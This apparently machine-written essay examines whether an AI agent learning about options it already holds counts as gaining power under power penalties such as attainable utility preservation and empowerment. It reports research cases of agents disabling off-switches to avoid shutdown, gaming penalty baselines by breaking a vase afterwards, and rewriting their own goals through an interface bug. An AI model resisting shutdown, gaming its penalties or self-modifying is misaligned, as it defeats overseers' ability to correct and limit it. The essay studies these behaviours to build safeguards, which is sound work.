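# Whether learning about one's own options counts as gaining power

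## Power penalties and the problem of options already held

A power penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward when the agent's power, by some chosen measure, rises or changes. The reward is the number that the agent's training or planning tries to maximize, so a plan that gains power on the way to a goal scores lower than one that reaches the same goal without gaining power. The penalty most obviously applies when an agent acquires something new, such as money, extra computers or wider permissions. But an agent can also discover an option it already had. Only its knowledge changes, but it may now be able to form a plan that it couldn't have formed before. Proposals for power penalties seldom specify whether the penalty should apply in this case.

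### Why charge for power at all

Resources and staying switched on usually help an agent, whatever its goal. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with Marvin Minsky's thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture. The machine would do best to turn the whole planet into computing hardware, even with no ill will toward anyone. The general claim that most goals are best served by gaining power and resources is called instrumental convergence. Turner proves a version of it for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. In a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown.

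How far this applies to a real system depends on which goals the system is likely to have. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes this its main reservation, arguing that quantitative claims need precise assumptions about the distribution of possible goals. It also grants that the exact figure hardly matters for catastrophic risk, since a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. Current models show little tendency to seek power unprompted. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven frontier language models administer a Linux machine, over 2,800 tasks, and estimated that each sought power between 0 and about 5 percent of the time. But routine administration is a mild test, and the penalties are meant for more capable agents with longer plans.

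Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, list "power aversion" among the field's open problems and suggest applying a penalty directly to models. They add that people will have reasons to build systems that acquire power, because such systems are more useful. Part of the appeal of a penalty is that designers only have to penalize power, rather than write down everything they value or list every kind of damage an agent might do. It is unclear whether this works, and Turner says that the thesis offers no reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

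### Measuring power by what an agent could achieve

To calculate a penalty for gaining power, designers need a measure of power, a baseline to compare it with, and a world model, meaning the agent's own predictions of what follows from its actions.

For an agent built on a language model, one of the simplest measures of power is the set of tools it can call. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure. Its software runs on the server that supplies the tools, predicts which of them could lead to an unsafe state, and removes those from the list before the agent chooses its next step. SafeMCP limits power instead of penalizing it, but both methods need a way to measure it. A more abstract measure is empowerment, the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions could carry to its later sensor readings.

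The best-developed penalty uses a measure called attainable utility, which goes back to Turner (2018). *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes power as a position from which it is relatively easy to achieve arbitrary goals. The attainable utility for a goal is the best expected score the agent could get on it from its current position by acting as well as possible. Turner illustrates this with money, distinguishing the dollars someone has from the additional dollars they could get within a year by acting optimally. A newly qualified surgeon with an empty bank account has good prospects of earning money within the year.

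Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, charges an agent for changing such scores. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give a formula that comes to this:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Here s is the agent's present state, a is an action it might take, and R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task. The designers also supply n auxiliary goals, which may be unrelated to the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility for auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a now and then pursues goal i as well as it can, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. Qᵢ(s, no-op) is the same quantity if the agent does nothing this step. The vertical bars remove the sign of the difference, so gains and losses are penalized equally. Dividing the sum of these differences by n gives the average change, and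 λ sets how much that average counts against the task reward.

In an invented example, a factory robot is next to a master key and has two auxiliary goals, with attainable utilities of 0.4 and 0.6 if it does nothing. Picking up the key would raise the first to 0.9, because many doors would open, and lower the second to 0.5, because the detour takes time. The absolute changes are 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3, so with λ at 2 the penalty is 0.6. If picking up the key earns only 0.5 in task reward, the robot's net reward is −0.1, and it does better to leave the key alone.

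*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses an earlier version of the penalty, which divides the summed changes by the total attainable utility under the no-op so that the result doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary goals. An action that ends the agent's activity reduces every auxiliary score to zero, so its penalty is exactly λ. In the paper's small test worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and gave a reward of 1, so an agent with λ above 1 never reached it.

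Random auxiliary goals are thought to work because the ability to achieve one goal tends to go along with the ability to achieve others. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a sample of goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the rest, including whatever goal the designers ought to have specified. Five random goals sufficed in one of the 2019 test worlds. The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a far larger game, and there a single goal learned from random exploration was enough to help. In the SafeLife task with randomly appearing cells, the AUP agent earned 111 percent of the reward of an unpenalized agent and caused 39 percent of the side effects. In the 2018 essay, Turner guessed that the content of the goals hardly matters because achieving any of them depends on power.

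### Why gains cost as much as losses

AUP began as a method for avoiding damage, which lowers attainable utility. Penalizing increases as well needs a separate reason, and Turner and colleagues gave one in 2019. Suppose an agent predicts that it will be shut down soon unless it acts. An agent that is off can achieve nothing, so escaping shutdown raises its attainable utility for almost every goal. If AUP penalized only decreases, the agent could escape without penalty.

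In one test of attainable utility preservation (AUP), an agent in a small grid world was shut down after two steps unless it disabled an off-switch. A variant of AUP that penalized only decreases in the agent's ability to achieve other goals disabled the switch. The full version, which also penalizes increases, left the switch alone when planning several steps ahead.

A simpler version of AUP, which compared scores only one step ahead, failed the same test. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the discount rate Turner and colleagues used, disabling the switch at once gives an attainable utility of 250. Doing nothing for one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the agent has secured its own survival. Attainable utility already includes whatever the agent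 could do next, so an option the agent holds, and can work out how to use, is part of the score before the agent acts on it. Turner and colleagues fixed the problem by having the agent predict several further steps of inaction, by the end of which it has been switched off and its score is zero. The penalty for disabling the switch is then about 250.

### Choosing what to compare with

Because increases and decreases are both penalized, the choice of baseline matters a great deal. The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. But the world changes on its own, so an agent penalized for every departure from that state has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this problem but creates another. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from disposal. If the robot had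 never acted, the vase would be gone, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Its best plan is to save the vase, collect the reward and then dispose of the vase anyway.

The proposed answer is the stepwise inaction baseline. At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing, starting from wherever its earlier actions have brought it. The 2018 essay uses the example of a plan to open a door, walk across a room and sit down. To calculate the penalty for the walk, the agent predicts what it could achieve if it opened the door and then waited, and what it could achieve if it opened the door, walked across and then waited. The penalty is the size of the difference. Because the door is open in both cases, opening it adds nothing to the penalty for the walk. Similarly, a robot that has saved the vase is penalized once, for the rescue, and gains nothing by breaking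 the vase afterwards.

Doing nothing can be a harmful baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that an agent is not penalized for side effects that would also have followed from doing nothing. Someone who does nothing at the wheel of a moving car will crash it, so a penalty measured against that baseline would miss a good deal of careless driving. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better default, but concede that such defaults are hard to define without reference to a particular task.

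### Where the numbers come from

Every Q in the formula is a prediction, and in Turner's 2018 version the agent makes it with its own model. This was easy to overlook in the early experiments. The planning agents of 2019 had perfect models of their small environments, so they had nothing to learn about them. In SafeLife, the researchers trained the network that estimated the auxiliary scores and froze it before switching on the penalty, so nothing the agent learned afterwards could change the estimates.

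Agents outside such games see only part of their surroundings. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts AUP to that condition, as one of five parts in a design for an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. The agent assigns probabilities to the states the world might be in, and the penalty compares the expected value of each auxiliary goal under these beliefs before and after an action. These expected values can therefore change when an action changes only the agent's beliefs.

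The 2018 essay raises the possibility that an inaccurate model might let an agent have a large impact without being penalized. Turner leaned toward thinking this unlikely, reasoning that an agent with a terrible model would struggle to have a large impact at all. That is reasonable for an agent that is wrong about most things, but less reassuring for one that understands its surroundings well and lacks a single fact, such as the code to a door.

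### Discovery and acquisition

An option is something an agent could bring about from its current situation. Designers and psychologists also call this an "affordance". Suppose two software agents draft letters in an office, and each has a tool for sending e-mail outside the company. The first agent's tool has been on since installation, and the agent learns this on Monday by reading its configuration file. The second agent's tool has been off until Monday, when an administrator turns it on and tells the agent. By Monday evening, both agents can send e-mail outside the company and know that they can.

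Turning the tool on is an acquisition, a change in the world or in the agent's equipment that creates an option the agent did not have. Reading the file is a discovery, which changes what the agent knows about its options but not the options themselves. Before Monday, the agent whose tool was already on had a latent option, one it held but did not represent or did not know how to use. Anthropic reported a real case in September 2026. In a set of security tests, it had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

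A measure that counts the tools an agent can call registers only the administrator's act, while one that depends on what the agent can plan to achieve may register both. Existing practice does not settle which is right. Azarm and colleagues list "gathering unnecessary information" among the common signs of power-seeking, and they classify network reconnaissance as acquiring resources. Yet they also let their models explore the test machine freely to become familiar with it. Their distinction depends on whether the task requires the information, not on whether the information reveals an option the agent already had.

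### The panel and the keypad

Two examples of the problem are simple enough to work through with calculations. Each has a closed door, and getting through it would help with at least some of the auxiliary goals.

The panel has two buttons, and exactly one of them opens the door. The agent gives each button a probability of one half of being the right one. A label on the back of the panel identifies the right button, and the agent can turn the panel over and read it.

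The keypad accepts 10,000 codes, from 0000 to 9999, and exactly one opens the door. At first, the agent does not know which, so a single guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. At five seconds a try, finding the right code by guessing would take about seven hours on average and nearly fourteen at worst. The agent may also learn the code another way, for instance by finding it on a slip of paper.

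Neither the label nor the slip of paper changes the door. The agent could have pressed the right button before reading the label, and typed the right four digits before reading the slip. Still, most people would probably be comfortable saying that an agent in front of the two buttons could open the door, and much less comfortable saying so of an agent in front of the keypad.

Whether the agent's power grows when it reads the label or learns the code can be calculated once someone has fixed the measure of power and the model in which to compute it. Whether the penalty should apply depends on what the designers want it to prevent. They could agree that reading the label increased the agent's power and still choose not to penalize the reading, or deny that learning the code added any power and still want to penalize an agent for searching desk drawers to find it.

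## What it takes to have an option

Whether an agent has an option depends on what it could bring about, and "could" has more than one meaning. In the weakest sense, an agent can open a door if some sequence of actions available to it would open the door. In the strongest sense, it must also know which sequence would work. An agent that doesn't represent the possibility of opening the door at all falls short of this in a more basic way.

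Suppose three people stand in front of the keypad with its 10,000 possible codes. A caretaker knows the code. A visitor knows that some four digits open the door, but not which four. A small child has never connected the keypad with the door. All three are physically able to press the right digits, so in the weakest sense all three can open the door. The caretaker and the visitor think of opening it as something they might do, but only the caretaker knows how.

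If the weakest sense were the only one, learning a secret would never give anyone power. Anyone able to type could already log in to anyone else's bank account, and a thief who stole the password would gain nothing. But the weakest sense is still useful. The office agent could have sent a message before it read its configuration file, because its e-mail tool had been on since installation, and whoever is responsible for the agent would want to know that. The idea that a discovery leaves an agent's options unchanged also relies on the weakest sense. So does the idea of a latent option, since an agent can't fail to notice an option unless it already has it in some sense.

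### Effective and transparent ability

Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, describes Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know that the combination is 448-961-5237. She can dial it, and doing so would open the safe. Schwarz says she has an effective ability to open the safe, because some decision she could make would result in her opening it. She lacks a transparent ability, which would require her to know which decision that is.

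People use "can" both ways in ordinary speech. When they say that Usain Bolt can run 100 meters in 9.58 seconds, they mean an effective ability, since he can't choose to hit that exact time. When they say that someone can open a safe, they usually mean a transparent ability, since almost everyone can turn a dial and it would be pointless to say so.

Knowledge matters a great deal to questions of duty. Schwarz argues that even if opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, Maisy isn't obliged to open it, though she knows that some combination would work. An obligation is supposed to guide what she does, and this one couldn't, because she doesn't know which combination would work. The safe's owner has a different reason to ask what Maisy can do, which is to find out how easily Maisy could get at the contents. Maisy lacks only a number, which she might overhear.

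Peter Morriss argues in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) that people need different notions of power for different purposes, such as predicting what others could do to them, assigning responsibility, or judging a society. If so, whether power requires knowledge depends on the purpose. Someone assigning blame should ask what Maisy knew how to do, while someone guarding the safe should also consider what she might find out.

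Morriss also separates ability from "ableness", which depends on a person's present circumstances as well. Other philosophers draw a similar line between general and specific abilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities*, an example describes a trained tennis player miles from any court, who has the general ability to serve but not the specific one. Options are things an agent could do from its current situation, so having one is a matter of ableness or specific ability.

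### Luck and control

An agent that doesn't know which action would work may still succeed by luck, and philosophers disagree about whether that shows it had the ability. In *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, Anthony Kenny asks whether abilities follow the same formal rules as other kinds of possibility, and he thinks they don't. In one of his examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime, but Kenny denies that the player is able to hit it.

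The other example is a pack of cards. On request, a person can pick a card that is either red or black, since every card is one or the other. But the person can't pick a red card on request, and can't pick a black one on request either. Possibility works differently, because if it is possible that A or B happens, then either A is possible or B is. In symbols, with ◇ for "it is possible that" and ∨ for "or":

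◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B)

This rule holds even in the weakest standard logic of possibility, so Kenny concludes that ability is not a kind of possibility. Mark Brown replies that ability involves sets of possible outcomes. A person can do something if some available set contains only outcomes in which they do it. Drawing the top card corresponds to a set in which the card is sometimes red and sometimes black. The card is red or black in every outcome, but no available set contains only outcomes in which it is red.

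The panel with two buttons has the same structure. The agent can press either button, but it can't press the right one on request until it has read the label. If ability requires this kind of control, the label gives the agent an ability it lacked, just as the slip of paper does at the keypad.

Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, argues that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it, even if they had no control over the outcome. Suppose Susie, a small child, hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Most people would say there is a 0.1 percent chance that she will be able to hit it on her next throw. If ability required control, they should say zero, because they know that Susie has no control over where the dart goes. The evidence is thin, since it consists of Mandelkern's intuitions and some informal polling. People may also be estimating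 how likely Susie is to hit the bullseye instead of how likely she is to be able to hit it, although Mandelkern argues against this explanation.

On Mandelkern's view, the agent at the panel has a one-half chance of being able to open the door with its next press, and the agent at the keypad has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to open it with its next code. The two cases therefore differ in degree, but how much they differ depends on whether we subtract the chances or divide them. The label raises the chance of success by 0.5 and the slip raises it by 0.9999, about twice as much. But the label doubles the chance, while the slip multiplies it by 10,000. Anyone defining a numerical measure of power has to decide which comparison matters.

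### Plans that include finding out

So far the agent has had only one attempt. With more time it could look for the code or try many codes, so an account of what it can do has to cover plans in which it learns along the way. Robert Moore developed such an account for computer planning systems in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Action* (1980). Almost all of these systems had been designed as if they already had all the relevant information.

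A programmer could list the knowledge each action requires, such as the combination for opening a safe or the number for making a telephone call. Moore argues that nearly all such requirements come down to knowing what action to take. An agent can achieve a result by a simple action if it knows which action a description refers to and knows that performing that action will bring about the result. "Dial the combination of the safe" is a sound plan for opening any safe, but someone who doesn't know the combination can't tell which movements the phrase refers to. Anyone who understands combination dials can carry out "Dial 11L-22R-33L". Moore compares this second kind of description to a computer program, which a machine can execute as it stands.

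For a plan with several steps, the agent doesn't need to know every action in advance. It has to know what to do first, and that after each step it will know what to do next. Someone who has a safe's combination on a piece of paper but hasn't read it yet can therefore open the safe, by reading the paper and then dialing.

By this rule, an agent can already open the door if it knows that a slip of paper with the code is in the desk drawer. Reading the slip saves time later but adds nothing to what the agent can eventually achieve. An agent that has never heard of the slip doesn't have the plan of reading it and entering the code, so it gains more by coming across the slip.

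Even without the slip, the agent may have another plan, which is to type 0000, then 0001, and so on until the door opens. It knows what to do at every step, so in Moore's sense it can open the door, although this could take nearly fourteen hours. The agent at the panel also has a plan that is certain to work, but it needs at most two presses, which take seconds. This difference in time may be why people are happier to say that the agent at the panel could open the door.

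These plans work only if wrong attempts do no harm. If the keypad shuts down for good after three wrong codes, the agent has a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting in. If a wrong press bolts the door, the agent at the panel is in the same position as Kenny's card player.

### Knowing that a plan exists and knowing which one it is

*Constructive Knowledge*, a paper on the logic of strategic ability by Jamroga and Ågotnes, has a harsher version of the safe example, in which typing a wrong code shuts the vault and traps whoever is inside. A banker has set the code to 23087 and gone to lunch, and a robber is standing in front of the safe. The strategy of typing 23087 is certain to succeed. The robber knows that a successful strategy exists, because whatever the code is, typing it would work, but doesn't know which strategy it is.

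Jamroga and Ågotnes work with alternating-time temporal logic, a formal language for stating what agents can ensure no matter what others do. In its original version, agents always know the complete state of the world. An early extension allowed for ignorance, but the robber still had a winning strategy under it, which was to type 00000 if the code is 00000, 00001 if it is 00001, and so on. Nobody could follow these instructions without knowing the code. Most later versions therefore allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in situations the agent can't tell apart.

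"Type 23087" is a uniform strategy, though, so uniformity alone doesn't capture the robber's difficulty. Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability, each of which implies the ones above it in this list:

- The agent might happen to behave in a way that brings about the result, even if no uniform strategy describes that behavior.
- The agent has a uniform strategy that would work, whether or not it knows this.
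- The agent knows that it has such a strategy, but not necessarily which one.
- The agent knows which strategy would work.

The robber knows that a strategy exists but not which one. In logical terms, the difference lies in the order of "every" and "some". Let Q be the set of situations that the agent can't distinguish from the actual one:

Knowing that a strategy exists: for every situation in Q, some strategy works.

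Knowing which strategy works: some strategy works for every situation in Q.

For a visitor who gets one attempt at the keypad, Q contains 10,000 situations, one for each code. Each situation has a strategy that works, but no single strategy works in all of them. Reading the slip of paper eliminates 9,999 of the situations. With only one left, having a strategy for each situation is the same as having one strategy for all of them, so the visitor knows how to open the door.

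Judging ability by the actual situation alone gives odd results. In a simplified model with two codes, Jamroga and Ågotnes point out that before the banker sets the code, the robber has no uniform strategy for opening the safe, because either code might come up. Once the banker has chosen, the robber has such a strategy, despite having only waited and not knowing the code.

*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) calls an ability "objective" if it requires only a strategy that wins from the actual state. The paper focuses instead on "subjective" ability, which is more relevant to games such as poker and bridge, where a player wants a strategy that wins against every hand the opponents might hold. *Doing without action types*, by Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, similarly distinguishes causal from epistemic ability. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic*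 (2023) explains that some logicians introduced a separate operator for knowing how because combining the operators for "knows that" and "is able to" did not give a natural notion of it.

### Options the agent has never thought of

The robber knows what a safe is for, but the child at the keypad lacks even that basic knowledge. The psychologist J. J. Gibson used "affordance" for the ways things lend themselves to action, such as the walkability of a trail. William Gaver applied the idea to the design of technology in *Technology Affordances* (1991), distinguishing perceptible affordances, which people can see or otherwise sense, from hidden ones. A door handle looks like something to pull, but nothing on a screen may suggest that a certain key combination deletes a file. Gaver also notes that acting on one affordance can reveal another, as when someone grasps a handle and feels that it turns.

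Being unaware of an option is different from being unsure about it. The visitor can assign a probability to each of the 10,000 codes, but the child assigns no probability to opening the door with the keypad because the child has never thought of doing so.

In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) adapt the Markov decision process to cover decision makers who don't know all their options. Each state of the world has a fixed set of actions, but the decision maker starts out knowing about only some of them and can choose only from those. One special action, exploring, is always available. It never changes the state of the world and can only make the decision maker aware of a new action.

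A function D(j, t) gives the chance that the decision maker's t-th attempt at exploring a state will succeed, if there are j actions left to find and all earlier attempts have failed. The chance rises with each failed attempt when someone is feeling for the power button on a new phone, because they have fewer spots left to try. It can fall during the search for a mathematical proof, as the searcher may come to doubt that there is one. If each attempt is a random test from a fixed collection, the chance stays the same.

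Halpern and colleagues ask when the decision maker can learn to play near-optimally, which means scoring close to the best possible result with high probability. Suppose that the missing actions would improve the score and that no single attempt is sure to succeed. The answer then depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) and so on, which adds up the chances of success when one action is left to find. If this sum stays finite, no method can guarantee near-optimal play. In one of the paper's examples, D(1, t) is 1/(t + 1)². The chance of finding nothing in t attempts is then:

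(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

The chance that the decision maker still hasn't found the action is about 55 percent after ten attempts and 50.05 percent after a thousand, and it stays above 50 percent however long the search lasts. Knowing that exactly one action is missing, or how much it is worth, doesn't help.

If the sum grows without limit, the decision maker can learn to play near-optimally. Suppose D(1, t) is 1/(t + 1), which shrinks more slowly. The chance of finding nothing in t attempts is then also 1/(t + 1), so 99 attempts give a 99 percent chance of success. How long learning takes depends on how quickly the sum grows:

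| Sum of the chances over T attempts | Can the decision maker learn near-optimal play? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stays below a fixed limit | No | None is enough |
| Grows like ln(ln T) | Yes | Exponential |
| Grows like ln T | Yes | Polynomial |
| Grows in proportion to T | Yes | Polynomial |

Polynomial time grows as a power of the size of the problem and the reliability required, while exponential time grows much faster and soon becomes impractical. The learning algorithm that achieves these running times assumes that anything it hasn't tested enough gives the highest possible reward, which leads it to investigate. It stops exploring a state once it has explored there often enough to have probably found any new action.

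Random guessing at the keypad is like the last row of the table. Each guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so reaching a 99 percent chance of success takes about 46,000 guesses, or 64 hours at five seconds each. Trying the codes in order is much faster because it never repeats one.

The model assumes that the decision maker suspects something is missing, since otherwise they would have no reason to explore. It also assumes that they know the function D, which is a strong assumption for a real agent. Even so, the proofs show that an option can exist and still have a substantial chance of never being discovered. Counting such an option as part of the agent's power makes sense as a warning about what might happen, but not as a description of what the agent can plan.

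### Four ways of discovering

Exploring can mean discovering an option by observing something, being told, practicing, or thinking further about what the agent already knows.

Observation includes turning over the panel or reading the slip of paper. Moore describes observation as a filter that removes the possible courses of events that don't fit what the agent has seen. Some observations are useful only to an agent that understands them. Litmus paper shows whether a solution is acid only to someone who knows what the colors mean and that the paper has been in the solution. Similarly, an agent might notice that four of the keypad's keys are worn. If it infers that the code uses each of those digits once, only 24 codes are left, and it can try them all in two minutes.

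An agent can also learn from someone else. Jamroga and Ågotnes give the example of a company that hires consultants to work out a strategy for its staff to carry out, so the staff don't need to be able to devise it themselves. The consultants don't need to be able to run the factory. But the advice has to be in a form the recipient can use. An agent told that "the code is the manager's year of birth" can use the advice right away if it knows the year, but otherwise has to find out the year first.

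Practice is harder to classify. Moore imagines an expert on piano technique who knows every recommended fingering but can't play because they have never practiced. For Moore, the expert lacks a physical precondition rather than knowledge, which would make practice a form of acquisition. Philosophers disagree about this. Gilbert Ryle treated knowing how to do something as having the ability to do it, while Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue that it means knowing, of some way of acting, that it is a way to do the thing. Practice can also reveal what an agent's existing equipment can do. Halpern and colleagues mention humanoid robots with more than 20 degrees of freedom, whose designers can't program a movement for every kind of ground. A robot that experiments until it finds a way across uneven rocks has the same motors as before, but it may also have become better at controlling them.

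The last kind of discovery requires no new evidence. Suppose a note next to the keypad gives the code as the last four digits of 3 to the power of 100. This determines the code, 2001, but most people would need a few minutes and a pencil to work it out. An ideal planner, one that immediately sees everything that follows from its information, would know the code as soon as it read the note. A bounded planner, with limited time and memory, would discover it by doing the calculation.

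In Moore's logic, a person knows whatever is true in every situation compatible with their knowledge, so the logic describes ideal planners. The code is 2001 in every situation in which the note is correct, so anyone who trusts the note already counts as knowing the code. Halpern and colleagues allow for bounded planners. In their account of chess, exploring means thinking, and a player who thinks without finding a good move has wasted time. An ideal planner never discovers an option by thought alone, so a power penalty that models the agent as an ideal planner can't detect such discoveries. Real agents are all bounded, and a capable one may find many of its options by thinking.

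### Self-modification as a latent option

An agent's ability to change itself is a latent option with serious consequences. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that any agent that is part of its own environment and has versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers, can in principle modify itself. For example, a humanoid robot could plug itself into a computer terminal and patch its own code. More intelligent agents are more likely to find out how to do this.

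In one of the paper's examples, a generally intelligent agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's goal with one that always gives the maximum score. The agent has an effective ability to rewrite its own goal from the first move, since it can type any text. At first it may not know that this is possible. It might then suspect that there is a bug without knowing what to type, and finally work out the exact command. It needs no new equipment or wider permissions at any stage. However, using the command changes the agent itself, and other kinds of self-modification could give it abilities it never had, so a discovery can lead directly to acquisitions.

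Everitt and colleagues expect that it would be hard to keep a highly intelligent agent from figuring out how to modify itself, so they look for designs in which the agent doesn't want to make harmful changes. They conclude that being able to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates how a modification would affect its later behavior and judges the results by its current goals. They assume in their model that the agent can make any modification at any time, so it has nothing to discover about its ability to change itself. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and they argue that a design that is safe under it would also be safe for agents with fewer opportunities to modify themselves.

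## Empowerment and when it rises with knowledge

Empowerment expresses an agent's options as a single number. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire proposed it in 2005, partly to give robots a goal when they have no task. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because they like to be prepared. An agent that maximizes empowerment seeks situations where its actions could make the most difference. A power penalty based on empowerment would instead penalize the agent for entering those situations.

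Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) state in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that any sensor information about the starting state of the world can only increase empowerment. If so, an agent that read the label on the panel and learned which button opens the door would become more powerful. But "empowerment" can refer to three quantities here, and only one of them rises when the agent learns this.

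### Information and capacity

Empowerment treats the agent's surroundings as a communication channel, in which the agent sends a signal by acting and receives it through its sensors a little later. The agent's empowerment is the most information this channel could carry.

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a 20 percent chance of happening has an entropy of 0.72 bits. For a sensor reading S′ that takes each value s′ with probability p(s′), the entropy is:

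H(S′) = −Σ p(s′) · log₂ p(s′)

The mutual information between an action A and the later reading S′ is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose an agent flips a coin to decide whether to turn a lamp on or off. If the switch always works, knowing the agent's choice removes the full bit of uncertainty about the lamp's state, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp flickers at random regardless, the mutual information is zero.

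Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. Capacity is the highest value that any mix of actions could give, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to sensors:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) shows why the maximum matters. Its example has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state and one to a different state. An agent that used them all equally often would get less than 0.1 bits. An agent that took the one different action half the time would get 1 bit, which reflects the two distinct results it can bring about. In the same way, the 9,999 wrong codes on the keypad don't reduce the agent's empowerment.

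Because empowerment is a maximum, it describes what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. When every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. An agent that can move to any of four squares has 2 bits of empowerment. For longer plans, researchers treat a sequence of n actions as a single action and call the result n-step empowerment.

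### Only what the agent can sense

An effect counts toward empowerment only if it reaches the agent's sensors. If an agent can unlock a door in another building but never finds out whether it opened, that ability adds nothing to its empowerment. This restriction makes sense for a robot that uses empowerment to choose where to go. It would be a weakness in a power penalty, because the penalty would miss any influence the agent can't observe.

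The choice of sensors can also determine whether learning changes an agent's empowerment. Suppose the keypad has a display that shows the digits typed, and the agent can read it. Each of the 10,000 codes then produces a different reading, and so does typing nothing, which makes 10,001 distinguishable outcomes, or about 13.3 bits. The agent already knows that typing 4821 will make the display show 4821. If it learns that 4821 is also the door code, the number of outcomes it can produce on demand stays the same. Its empowerment stays at 13.3 bits, even though it has learned how to open the door. The calculations below therefore assume that the agent's only sensor reports whether the door is open.

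### Three quantities for two doors

The true channel is the actual relation between the agent's actions and their outcomes, whatever the agent believes. Suppose the left button on the panel opens the door, while pressing the other button or doing nothing leaves it closed. The agent can produce two distinguishable outcomes, so the capacity of the true channel is 1 bit. Reading the label doesn't change what the buttons do, so the capacity is still 1 bit.

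The belief-averaged channel is the same relation as the agent predicts it, averaged over its uncertainty. Before reading the label, the agent expects either button to open the door with probability one half. It also knows that the door will stay closed if it does nothing. The mix of actions that gives the most information is to press a button 40 percent of the time. The door then opens 20 percent of the time, so the entropy of the reading is 0.72 bits. If the agent did nothing, no uncertainty remains, but if it pressed a button, a full bit remains. The average is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bits, which gives:

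0.72 − 0.4 = 0.32 bits, or exactly log₂ 1.25

After reading the label, the agent correctly predicts what each button does, and the capacity of this channel rises to 1 bit. Without the no-op, the capacity before reading would be zero, because the agent would be choosing between two buttons with the same predicted effect.

A third quantity is the average of the capacities the agent thinks possible. The agent considers two panels possible, one with a working left button and one with a working right button. Each has a capacity of 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit both before and after the agent reads the label.

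The keypad works the same way. Its true channel has a capacity of 1 bit, as does the channel for every keypad the agent thinks possible. But if the agent gives each code a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the door, the belief-averaged channel has a capacity of about 0.00005 bits until the agent learns the code.

| Capacity in bits, for one attempt | Panel, before the label | Panel, after | Keypad, before the slip | Keypad, after |
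|---|---|---|---|---|
| True channel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Belief-averaged channel | 0.32 | 1 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| Average of the capacities the agent thinks possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So the claim that empowerment rises with knowledge holds for the belief-averaged channel but not for the other two quantities. A penalty on the belief-averaged figure would penalize 0.68 bits when the agent reads the label and almost exactly 1 bit when it learns the code. The second penalty is only about one and a half times the first, although the code was 5,000 times harder to guess.

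The average of possible capacities can be high even if the agent has no idea which action to take, so it resembles knowing that some strategy works. The capacity of the belief-averaged channel is high only if the agent has actions whose results it can predict.

The belief-averaged figure is also ambiguous. Suppose another panel has a single button that opens the door at random half the time. Its true channel has a capacity of 0.32 bits, and an agent that knows everything about the panel will calculate the same number. Anyone who sees only 0.32 bits can't tell whether the agent faces real randomness or has something left to discover. Salge and colleagues raise this as an open problem for agents that learn their own models. The average of possible capacities separates the two cases, since it is 1 bit for the labeled panel and 0.32 bits for the random one.

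### Why learning can't lower the figure on average

The rise in the belief-averaged figure reflects the general result that capacity is a convex function of the channel. When several channels are averaged into one, the capacity of the result is never higher than the average of their separate capacities.

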